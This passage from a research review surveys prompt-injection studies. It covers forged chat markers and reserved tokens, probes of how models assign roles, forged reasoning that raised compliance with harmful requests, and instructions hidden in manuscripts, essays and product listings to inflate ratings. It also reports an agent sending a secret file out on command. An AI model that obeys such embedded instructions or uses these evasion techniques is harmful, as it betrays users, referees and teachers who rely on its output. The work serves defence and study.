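The experiments by Yang and colleagues had a similar ceiling effect. They gave five open models 296 short tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, with an injected instruction to output a code. The instruction succeeded 99.9% of the time in a forged user message marked with reserved tokens, 92.8% when the same markers were written in ordinary tokens, and 62.4% without markers. Markers in ordinary tokens therefore added 30.4 points. Reserved tokens added only 7.1 more, but the most they could have added was 7.2.

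They then warned the model in the system message to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table shows the success rates with this warning.

| Model | No markers | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
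| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly all the plain injections but almost none of those with reserved tokens. Gemma mostly followed the warning whatever the attacker did, and GPT-OSS ignored it. Reserved tokens seem to help an attacker most when the model would otherwise resist. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and reserved tokens added 0.3 points against it in the short tasks without the warning, 48 with the warning and 58 in InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, so a single figure for their effect would mean very little.

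### What the tokeniser setting leaves open

An operator who turns on split_special_tokens puts the model in the split condition, but only for tokens that the model's developers declared special. Developers usually declare role markers special, but they often don't do the same for the markers around tool calls and tool results, even though agents read untrusted tool output between them.

Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenisers they could load, which had 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, an attacker can still turn between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers into reserved tokens even with the setting on. Yang and colleagues counted slightly differently and got a similar figure. With the setting on, 56.6% of their 256 tokenisers still let typed text become a reserved token. The share was 84.7%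 for tokenisers from Qwen and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two groups agree on which markers the setting misses, though their samples probably overlap because both drew on popular open models.

A forged tool result is a weaker attack than a forged system message, succeeding 25 points less often on Qwen3-8B. But its reserved tokens still matter, with identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested. In the short tasks without the warning, forged tool results succeeded against Qwen3.8 27B in 66.2% of cases with reserved tokens and 14.5% without them.

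Both groups propose much the same fix. The server encodes outside text with a copy of the tokeniser that lacks the list of special tokens, so no string in that text can produce a special token. The software must therefore track which text came from outside. The fix changed no tokens in 545 ordinary AgentDojo tool outputs, and average accuracy on the short tasks was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without.

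Some operators delete the markers instead, which damages documents that quote them. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a block of text. Accuracy was 8.5% with standard tokenisation, partly because a model that copies a marker may produce the token that ends its reply. Deleting the markers lowered accuracy to 2.2%, and the separate encoding raised it to 59.9%.

The repair can backfire, however. In the tests without the warning, it raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, and the rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 25.7% to 90.9%. With the reserved tokens gone, the attacker's instruction stays inside the user's current message, which the model is about to answer. Operators should therefore test the repair on the model they use before relying on it.

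Separate encoding also protects much less against an attacker who adapts to it. MetaBreak, a 2026 study of attacks on online services, had already bypassed simple filters for special tokens by using ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues measured the highest success rate an attacker could reach in the direct-harm cases, first with six variants fixed in advance and then with an adaptive search.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed variants | Defence, adaptive attacker |
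|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

On Llama 3.1, the defence took 45.2 points from the attacker with fixed variants and 5.8 from the adaptive one.

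## How models decide who is speaking

If a model identified speakers by looking back to the most recent reserved token, it would never mistake a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens for a real one. It is puzzling that models don't rely on this lookup, since it is easy and the information is always available.

Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model treats text as if it came from a different role than the one that supplied it. They argue that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds. The identity gaps that Zhan and colleagues measured suggest that at least some models rely mainly on the reserved token instead. Edelman and colleagues think each model uses its own mixture of cues.

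### Rules that agree until someone attacks

The referee's request about the moss manuscript is short, asks for something, and comes after the standing instructions, immediately following a user marker. Tool output usually looks different, with field names, brackets and long passages that ask for nothing. A model could therefore correctly recognise the request from its style, meaning, position, layout or marker alone. Ordinary training rewards learning any of these cues because each can help the model predict the next token.

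Edelman and colleagues worked out the consequences on paper for a network of two layers. In simplified form, the network computes a score for each message:

role score = (1 − w) × content score + w × label score

A positive score indicates that the user is speaking, and a negative score indicates a tool. The content score is an average over nearby tokens. In that average, a word ten times as common in users' messages as in tool output counts as log 10, or about 2.3. The label score is +1 if the last role name is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w is between 0 and 1.

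Suppose some ordinary tool output has a content score of −0.8 and a label score of −1. The network classifies it as tool output whatever w is, so ordinary conversations never reveal the effect of w. If the output contains a request in the style of a user, the content score might be +0.8 instead, and the network then classifies it as user text for any w below 0.44.

A second setting controls whether the network accepts a role name that follows an imitation marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network that accepts such names and one that ignores them compute exactly the same values in conversations without imitation markers, so training on those conversations can't favour the safer network. The table shows what three pure rules do under attack.

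| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Forged structure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Trust any marker | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only reserved markers | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The researchers chose this network's weights by hand to make the proof work, so real models may do something else.

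### Measuring the role a model assigns

Ye and colleagues wanted to see which role a model assigns to text before acting on it. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token). Training a probe on ordinary chats would not have worked, because users' messages have user markers and also sound like users, so the probe could have learned to detect either the markers or the style.

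To train the probe, the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the private working that some models write before they answer). The words stayed the same across the five versions, and filler kept their positions comparable, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the activations. For each token, the probe gives a probability for every role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness".

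They first tried the probes on a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role, while the user's words scored 3% and the assistant's 5%. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

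In a next test closer to prompt injection, Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 real conversations and compared their Userness inside user markers and inside tool markers.

| Model | Userness in user markers | Userness in tool markers | Tool probability in tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
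| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the second column stayed between 76% and 88%, only 3 to 12 points below its value with the correct markers. It would be near zero if the markers decided which role the model assigns to the text. Relabelling had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which kept 85% to 98% of its probability for the assistant role inside tool markers.

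In these results, style and markers shift a model's activations in the same direction, and style shifts them further. This doesn't show that the model uses that direction when it decides what to obey, so Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness predicts behaviour.

The researchers wrote 212 templates around one fixed command, which told an agent to send a secret file to an outside server. Of these, 73 stated plainly whose text it was, 42 used the chat formats of other models, 67 used slightly altered versions of such formats, and 30 named no role. The agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, read the command in a web page that the user had asked it to summarise. The researchers measured Userness only on the command, not on the template around it. Templates that named the user made up 24% of the collection but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 trials, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the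 group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

In a regression on the same trials, Userness predicts success even among templates that name the same role, so naming the user doesn't fully explain the result. Raising Userness from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by about 11, while naming the user instead of the assistant at a fixed Userness multiplies them by only 2.3. Some templates may still raise Userness and obedience independently, because the researchers could change the template but not Userness directly.

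### Forged reasoning

Written reasoning is useful only if the model acts on its conclusions, which gives attackers a reason to imitate it. Ye and colleagues had a second model write false reasoning, in the target model's style, for why a forbidden request was acceptable. They then added it to the user's message without any fake markers. Across six OpenAI models, this raised compliance with a standard set of 313 harmful requests from between 0% and 4% to an average of 60%. The three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52% of the requests, and the other three with more than 80%.

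The forgeries' success depended heavily on their wording and hardly at all on the quality of their arguments. Those that gave plausible grounds for complying succeeded 63% of the time, and those that gave absurd grounds, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time. When the second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries' probability for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries, probably because they exaggerated its mannerisms.

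This is good evidence that style matters when the marker stays the same. It can't show whether style outweighs the marker, because every version arrived in a genuine user message and none contained a competing marker.

In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a longer account of the work from June 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell note that closed frontier models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models still judge by style, but more strictly. Ye and colleagues consider this distrust a safety problem in itself, because a model that doubts its own reasoning may not act on it, and human overseers can then learn less from the reasoning about what the model will do. They give no figures for the increased resistance or its cause.

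### Shortcuts in learning roles

A model may resist an attack because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, or only because the text resembles attacks from its training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They gave GPT-3.5 a system message telling it to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message. A model that respects roles should refuse in the first case and comply in the second. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data meant to teach the instruction hierarchy, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training had taught the model to react to the sentence and made it less sensitive to who had written it.

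For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model couldn't memorise any. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a request. For example, if the task was to label questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply was "Hypothetical". They then attacked the model in a different setting, where it had to check passwords.

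The model had learned to recognise kinds of task instead of roles. It obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, apparently because grammar checks resembled the system tasks in its training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of attacks, which try to extract the system message, from 33% to 96%.

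The improved model had another shortcut, which was to give special weight to whatever was nearest the beginning of the text. A few generic sentences before the real system instruction, such as "You are an AI assistant", were enough to make it obey users again. In one test its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the instruction. To check whether distance was responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced the sentences with empty tokens. In another test they inserted nothing and changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. The instruction had less effect in both tests.

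Ye and colleagues later found a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b. Text at the very beginning scored close to 100% for the system role even without a marker, while a genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored 5%.

As another remedy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a gap of several hundred in the position IDs between the system and user messages, which shifts every token in the user's message. With training data that again had no swapped examples, the gap raised resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62% on Llama and from 70% to 92% on Gemma 2 9B. Training the vectors of the role markers instead raised it only to 35% and 75%. The gap helped less or not at all against some other attacks, and on Llama resistance to one set fell from 90% to 85%.

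The researchers suspect that markers are a weak signal because models see few of them in pretraining, but become very good at recognising where a text begins from the ordinary text they learn from. This guess fits the results. A marker appears only at the boundary, so the model has to carry its meaning forward to each later token.

### Asking the model who said what

Edelman and colleagues tested style and structure separately. They quoted a few words from a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

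In one version of the test, a single message held the contents of several real messages, with no markers between them. A user's words might then appear inside a tool result, and only their content would suggest that they came from the user. In the other version, the messages held random web text, so their content gave no clue about who was speaking, and imitation markers surrounded part of a message. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the first version but failed in the second. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content than by structure.

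The exact proportions are unreliable. Edelman and colleagues found that the results depend on how they word the question. They also tried several styles of imitation marker on each model and reported the most effective, which biases the comparison towards structure. But the contrast between the two models is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models rely on the same cue.

To see where such differences might come from, they trained small two-layer networks from scratch on artificial conversations. Users, tools and the assistant each drew their words from different distributions, and the assistant's depended on whether it was answering a user or a tool. Training had three stages:

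1. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had reserved markers.
3. In adversarial training, half the conversations contained a message with words from the wrong role, and the network had to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the networks handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored forged structure, but misleading content caused errors. Their attention went to the nearby words. After the third stage, they handled misleading content correctly, and their attention had moved to the most recent role name at what looked like the start of a message. They didn't distinguish reserved markers from imitations, so forged structure now caused errors. An attack that combined both cues worked before and after the adversarial training, with only a slight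 drop.

The setup made this outcome fairly likely, because the networks had learned in pretraining that markers written in ordinary tokens show who is speaking. Real models have probably learned much the same from interviews, plays and chat logs.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on the attribution question, once with misleading content and once with forged structure. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on forgeries it had not seen in training.

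| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against misleading content helped a little against forged structure, but not in the format that matters most for this model. Training against forged structure did not help against misleading content. This supports the view that the two cues work separately. These results can't confirm that resisting one cue makes a model more vulnerable to the other, as it did in the small networks, because Qwen3.5-27B already got every forgery wrong and couldn't do worse. The fine-tuned versions had also learned to answer a question about who is speaking, and a model may answer that correctly and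 still carry out the request.

### Conflicts without any forgery

Models have to choose between speakers even when no speaker is impersonating another. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied harmless instructions that contradict one another, such as five messages that each ask for a different way of capitalising field names. The researchers kept the words fixed and varied the order, the role and a written label naming the source. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

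| Model family | Later of two messages wins | Operator's policy wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

(The first column covers lines from the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The operator's policy is in the system message, or the developer message on gpt-oss.)

Qwen 3 mostly follows whichever instruction came last, while gpt-oss mostly follows the developer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank its roles, which may explain the difference, though the two families also use different chat formats. gpt-oss-20b follows the policy only 35% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b only 51%, if replies that follow no instruction are counted as failures to follow the policy.

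The genuine tool role offered limited protection. When a user's line conflicted with an undisguised line in a tool result, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of cases, but Qwen3-8B with reasoning on did so in only 56%.

Message boundaries made a large difference by themselves. The first of two conflicting lines won in 72% to 95% of cases when both were in the same message, but in 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the first line's share dropped from 73% to 28%. Laddha and colleagues did not test forged boundaries, but their result suggests one reason forgeries work. If a forged boundary were as convincing as a real one, an injected line placed second in that setup would win 72% of the time instead of 27%, even without claiming a higher role.

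Written labels sometimes also worked better than real roles. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, when an operator's policy came first, every model followed it over a competing instruction less often if it was in the real system message than if it was labelled text in a user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system message in these tasks also contained tool descriptions, which may have weakened the policy's effect. No model showed this drop in tasks about output format, which had no tool descriptions.

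Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found even sharper differences between models in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. They measured how often each model followed the first instruction when both were in the user's message, and how often it did when the first was in the system message instead. Moving the first instruction to the system message raised that share by 45 percentage points on Gemma 4 31B and by 20 on gpt-oss-20b. It made almost no difference on two models and lowered the share on three, including by 29 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message only 10% of the time.

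Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the last group as "anti-hierarchy", but the experiments of Laddha and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 may simply tend to follow the latest message, whether or not the earlier one is a system message. Moving the first instruction into the system message also puts the two instructions in separate messages, and that alone can lower compliance with the first one by 20 points or more.

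### Whether the accounts conflict

Ye and colleagues have the best evidence for style, but it comes largely from gpt-oss-20b, whose behaviour is also the main difficulty for their account. Their probe barely registered a system message late in the text. Yet Laddha and colleagues found that the two gpt-oss models followed a developer message at the end of the conversation in 88% of cases, compared with 54% to 63% for the same words as labelled text in a user message. The tests differ, because gpt-oss has separate system and developer roles, and because the late message in the probe test was a stock introduction that conflicted with nothing. But real markers clearly affect what gpt-oss does, even where the probe shows almost no trace of them. The claim that style overrides markers in the model's activations may be correct without fully explaining its behaviour.

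The evidence for the reserved token comes from Zhan and colleagues, who changed the markers around identical text, so style could not have caused the gaps they found. Their results don't directly contradict the style account, because Ye and colleagues varied the style of text under a given marker and used different models. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give one model requests in both a user's style and a neutral style, each with reserved markers, with imitation markers and with none.

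An attack can succeed without reserved tokens, as the forged conversations of Edelman and colleagues did. Reserved tokens do matter on Llama 3.1 8B, but their effect may have little to do with rank. This model rarely defers to genuine system messages, and Zhan and colleagues found that unrelated reserved tokens worked nearly as well as the proper role marker. Both facts make sense if the token mainly marks the start of a new message and Llama follows the newest message. The name of the role still matters on Qwen3-8B, where forged tool results did worse than forged system messages.

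The remaining view is that the mixture varies by model. It fits all the experiments, partly because it rules out so little. Edelman and colleagues warn that one model may use different cues in different contexts, so a table of the cues each model uses would be of little use to an operator. The view's one useful prediction is that training against one kind of forgery will leave others open, and the fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-27B supports this. The view could also explain why commercial models now resist many familiar injections but remain open to forged conversations that combine style and structure.

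Better role perception would not help much with the moss manuscript, however, because the manuscript and the referee's request both have the user role. A model can tell the referee's words from the author's only by style, meaning, position and layout, and the author controls most of those.

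## Evidence from manuscripts and graded documents

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put hidden instructions into manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal publication. The researchers used white letters or type too small to notice, and asked any AI reader for a favourable review. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to the passage that Schneier (2025) quotes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*.

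Lin searched for known phrases and found one more such preprint than the newspaper had. Of the 18 prompts, ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The remaining three gave the model an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no such text with the same searches on four other preprint sites, or in published papers on Google Scholar.

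This doesn't show that authors in other fields abstain, because such searches miss unfamiliar wording and can't reach the private copies that referees receive.

### Chat markers in rejected papers

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden text of this kind works and whether forged chat markers help it. They used 26 papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected, so that a model would have less reason to praise them without the hidden text. To get realistic requests, they asked researchers how they would ask a chatbot to write a review. Only four answered, an associate professor and three doctoral students, and their requests ran from 130 to more than 1,000 words. The team added the hidden text to each PDF in tiny white type and uploaded the file to ChatGPT by hand, as a hurried referee might. They tried every combination of paper,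 request and hidden text ten times on GPT-4o.

Each hidden text opened with an imitation user marker to look like part of the referee's request. Two versions asked for a high rating. Two others were meant to leave a trace in the review, by having the model either swap some letters for look-alikes or mention an irrelevant theorem. The last imitated a user in personal crisis so that the model would offer help instead of a review.

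| Hidden text | GPT-4o, 26 papers | o3, 2 papers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean rating out of 10) | 7.93 | 6.40 | 7.23 |
| High rating, first wording (mean rating) | 9.79 | 9.39 | 7.78 |
| High rating, second wording (mean rating) | 9.01 | 8.22 | 8.19 |
| Swap letters (success rate) | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Mention a theorem (success rate) | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| Prevent a review (success rate) | 100% | 100% | 35% |

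GPT-4o gave the untouched papers almost 8 out of 10, although ICLR had rejected all of them, so a referee who trusted the model would have been far too generous even without an attack. The wording of the referee's request also mattered. GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 17% of reviews with one of the four requests and in 65% with another.

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks more resistant, but the comparison between model families isn't quite fair. The marker that worked on GPT-4o did poorly on Gemini, so Collu and colleagues tried others until they found one that worked, and they suspect a better one exists. Dozens of markers failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Collu and colleagues then rewrote the crisis message in the format of a published system prompt for an earlier Claude model, and it prevented a review in all 40 attempts. These success rates were measured after a search for attacks that worked, so they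 show what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than how often a first guess works.

To measure the marker's effect, the team removed it from two of the attacks and repeated them on GPT-4o with two papers. The success rate of the letter-swapping instruction fell from 0.90 to 0 on one paper and from 0.95 to 0.05 on the other. The crisis message's rate fell less, from 1.00 to 0.93 and 0.80, probably because a model may respond to a person in distress wherever the words appear, whereas the letter-swapping instruction makes sense only as part of the referee's request. The crisis message also appeared on every page, while the letter-swapping instruction appeared once. The experiment left out the two attacks on the rating, so it doesn't show how much a marker adds to a score.

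Another experiment on the same two papers disguised the letter-swapping attack. One version split telltale words with hyphens, the other put look-alike letters in them, and both put look-alikes in the marker. Success fell from 0.93 to 0.79 (63 of 80 attempts) for each version. A marker containing a Cyrillic letter can't become a reserved token, but the attack still usually worked with one and almost never worked without a marker, so GPT-4o must have responded to text that only resembled a message boundary. By contrast, Chang and colleagues found that look-alike letters cancelled the markers' effect on open models.

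A keyword search would miss both disguises, and normalisation would repair only the look-alikes. Translating the hidden text into another language worked less well for the attacker. In a small test, changing the software that reads the PDF was no protection. ChatPDF, which uses its own extraction program, swapped the letters every time and mentioned the theorem in five of six attempts.

Collu and colleagues also tried five of the prompts that real authors had hidden in preprints. The prompts had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings of two papers. The researchers attribute this to the missing markers and the conflict with the referee's instructions. However, a much longer text from an earlier study raised the ratings without any marker, so a marker can't be essential. The two papers' ratings also started at about 8, which left little room for improvement.

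### The same prompts on other models

Real authors' prompts worked quite well on other models. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, first posted in November 2025, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues took one prompt of each type that Lin had found and hid it, without adding chat markers, on the last page of 100 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 submissions. Five models each rated every paper three times from its extracted text. A reviewer model given only page images would not have seen the hidden text.

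The table shows the mean ratings out of 10. Human referees had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| Reviewer model | No hidden text | Positive review | Accept paper | Both | Detailed outline | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 | 9.95 |
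| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

Among the fixed prompts, most models gave their highest ratings to the combined prompt, which orders them to drop their instructions and also gives reasons for acceptance. With GPT-5, the reasons alone raised the rating by 0.82, but adding the order cut the gain to 0.20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training made GPT-5 resist such orders and discount the text around them. The outline, which has no such order and reads like a conference's guidance to its referees, raised GPT-5's rating by 1.24. Leaving out the order would therefore raise GPT-5's rating more and also give a phrase filter less to detect.

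For the last column, a language model rewrote the combined prompt up to three times, after seeing the review and rating that each version had produced. The researchers recorded the highest rating from each series. Ratings vary between runs, so choosing the highest of several would raise the average even if the rewriting did nothing. That could explain some of GPT-5's increase, but it could hardly explain the increase on Gemini, where one rewrite of the plain request for a positive review raised the average from 6.92 to 9.18.

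Refined prompts didn't always carry over to other models. Those developed on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.15. Those developed on Gemini often assigned the model a role, and they raised GPT-5's ratings by 1.04. The position of the hidden text made no real difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Asking the reviewer model to look for attacks

Zhou and colleagues then tried a defence on DeepSeek. They told the model to search each paper for manipulative instructions and report them before scoring it. In another version, a separate call to the model searched the paper, and software deleted whatever the search found before the reviewer saw the paper. The table compares the results with the ratings the same papers received without hidden text, which averaged 7.06.

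| Defence | Attacks detected | Mean rating | Papers rated over 1.5 too high | Papers rated over 1.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and score together | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Detect first, score separately | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Detect first, with the detector told it is a reviewer | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| Detect and score together, adaptive attacker | 24% | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

The combined version's errors cancel out, which makes it look successful on average. It left 25 papers with inflated ratings and marked 17 down, apparently as a penalty for the attack it had detected. Separating the steps removed this penalty because the scoring model never received the injected text. It also gave the attacker less influence over the score, which is probably why the separated version had fewer inflated ratings even though its detection rate was 97%, compared with 99% for the combined version.

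The high detection rates are partly due to the detector's instructions, which describe the typical wording of the known prompts. When another model was told to write new hidden text that would avoid detection, the combined defence found it in only 24 of 100 papers. Avoiding detection made the attack less effective, with an average rating of 8.11 compared with 10.00 for undefended attacks. The researchers did not try the adaptive attack on the separated version, so its advantage may not hold against an attacker who knows about it. These results also leave the detector's false positive rate unknown.

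*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One keeps generating new hidden prompts, while the other, the reviewer, learns to write the same review with and without them. The paper reports that this training resists adaptive attacks better than fixed defences do.

### Newer models and a larger sample

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested twelve models on 898 papers from three conferences. They hid a short instruction to be positive by using a doctored font that displays different letters from those stored in the file. A person sees a harmless line in ordinary black type, while extraction software outputs the instruction. Checks for white or tiny text would miss it, but comparing the page image with the extracted text would reveal it.

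They looked only at papers that a model had rated below 8 without the instruction, and counted how many it rated 8 or higher with the instruction added.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
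| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. GPT-5.4 rated 7% to 13% of the papers higher the second time, but this may be mostly chance, because some papers with a low first rating will do better on a second reading anyway. Some of the other percentages come from small groups, such as the 13.3% of ICLR 2025 papers (about 40) that Gemini 3 Flash rated below 8.

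High baseline ratings also affect earlier results. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found that hidden instructions raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. That average includes many papers whose ratings had little room to rise. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that injections clearly affected most models and apparently failed on some, but it also reports a strong positive bias in the models' reviews of unaltered papers.

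The best evidence on grading comes from *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. Models graded 72 student essays and 72 longer research papers on a ten-point rubric. They saw each document both unaltered and with a demand for full marks, either one sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. Repeating each combination ten times gave roughly 40,000 trials.

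The demands raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.6 percentage points, about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. They raised scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points. Unlike the other stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro scored research papers more than 10 percentage points higher when the long demand came at the beginning or in the middle, though the demand had no effect at the end.

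Results on where injected text works best differ even within the Gemini family. Li and colleagues found that the end of the paper worked best on Gemini 3 Flash, where 87% of low-rated ICLR 2023 papers scored 8 or more with the text placed there. No position had worked better than the others on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a defender has no good reason to inspect one part of a document more closely than the rest.

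The models in the Wharton study almost never mentioned the demands they had resisted. The three stronger model families did so in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, in only 0.1%. Models mentioned the long demand less often (0.6%) than the short one (2.3%), perhaps partly because the long one included an instruction not to mention it. But nobody had asked the models to report anything. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for hidden prompts, it found 99% of them. The models and texts differ between the studies, but a teacher who wants to know about hidden instructions should evidently ask the model to look for them, and can't assume an essay is clean because the model doesn't mention any.

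### Product listings and reviews

In an online shop, many people with a stake in the outcome can write text that a model will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that summarises customer reviews. It can't buy anything or send messages, so the harm is limited to a biased summary, but a single reviewer could use that bias to promote one product or discredit its competitors.

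One review among many has less influence than a whole manuscript. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) contaminated one review in 100 to try to make Llama 4 declare the product useless. Two existing attacks succeeded in 7.0% and 0.2% of cases. Neither was designed for an attacker who doesn't know where in the list the review will appear, and genuine reviews that follow an injected instruction weaken its effect. Text optimised to work whatever the order of the reviews succeeded close to 100% of the time in most of their tests.

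A seller's product listing faces an additional obstacle because a shop's search engine has to select it before the model reads it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recreated this process with Amazon listings. A search engine picked ten listings for a customer's query, a model ranked them, and the same model then recommended three of the top five. Earlier studies gave the altered listing directly to the recommending model and reported success rates of up to about 80%.

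Altering a listing also changes how well it matches the query. When the researchers added a fixed instruction to ignore the task to listings that had ranked tenth, only 50.5% stayed in the top ten with keyword search and 68.0% with semantic search. Listings with persuasive text refined by another model stayed there in 87% to 98.5% of cases. Some attacks using optimised token strings succeeded less than 2% of the time over the whole process.

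Selection therefore adds a third factor to the earlier formula for the attack success rate. A customer review may not have to be selected, since a service that summarises a product's reviews can include them all.

Yin and colleagues also trained a small classifier on examples of these attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 97.3%. Liu's results suggest caution about this score, since classifiers do best on documents that resemble their training data. The researchers chose the model in these tests, Qwen3-8B, partly because it is easy to attack.

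### What conferences and publishers punish

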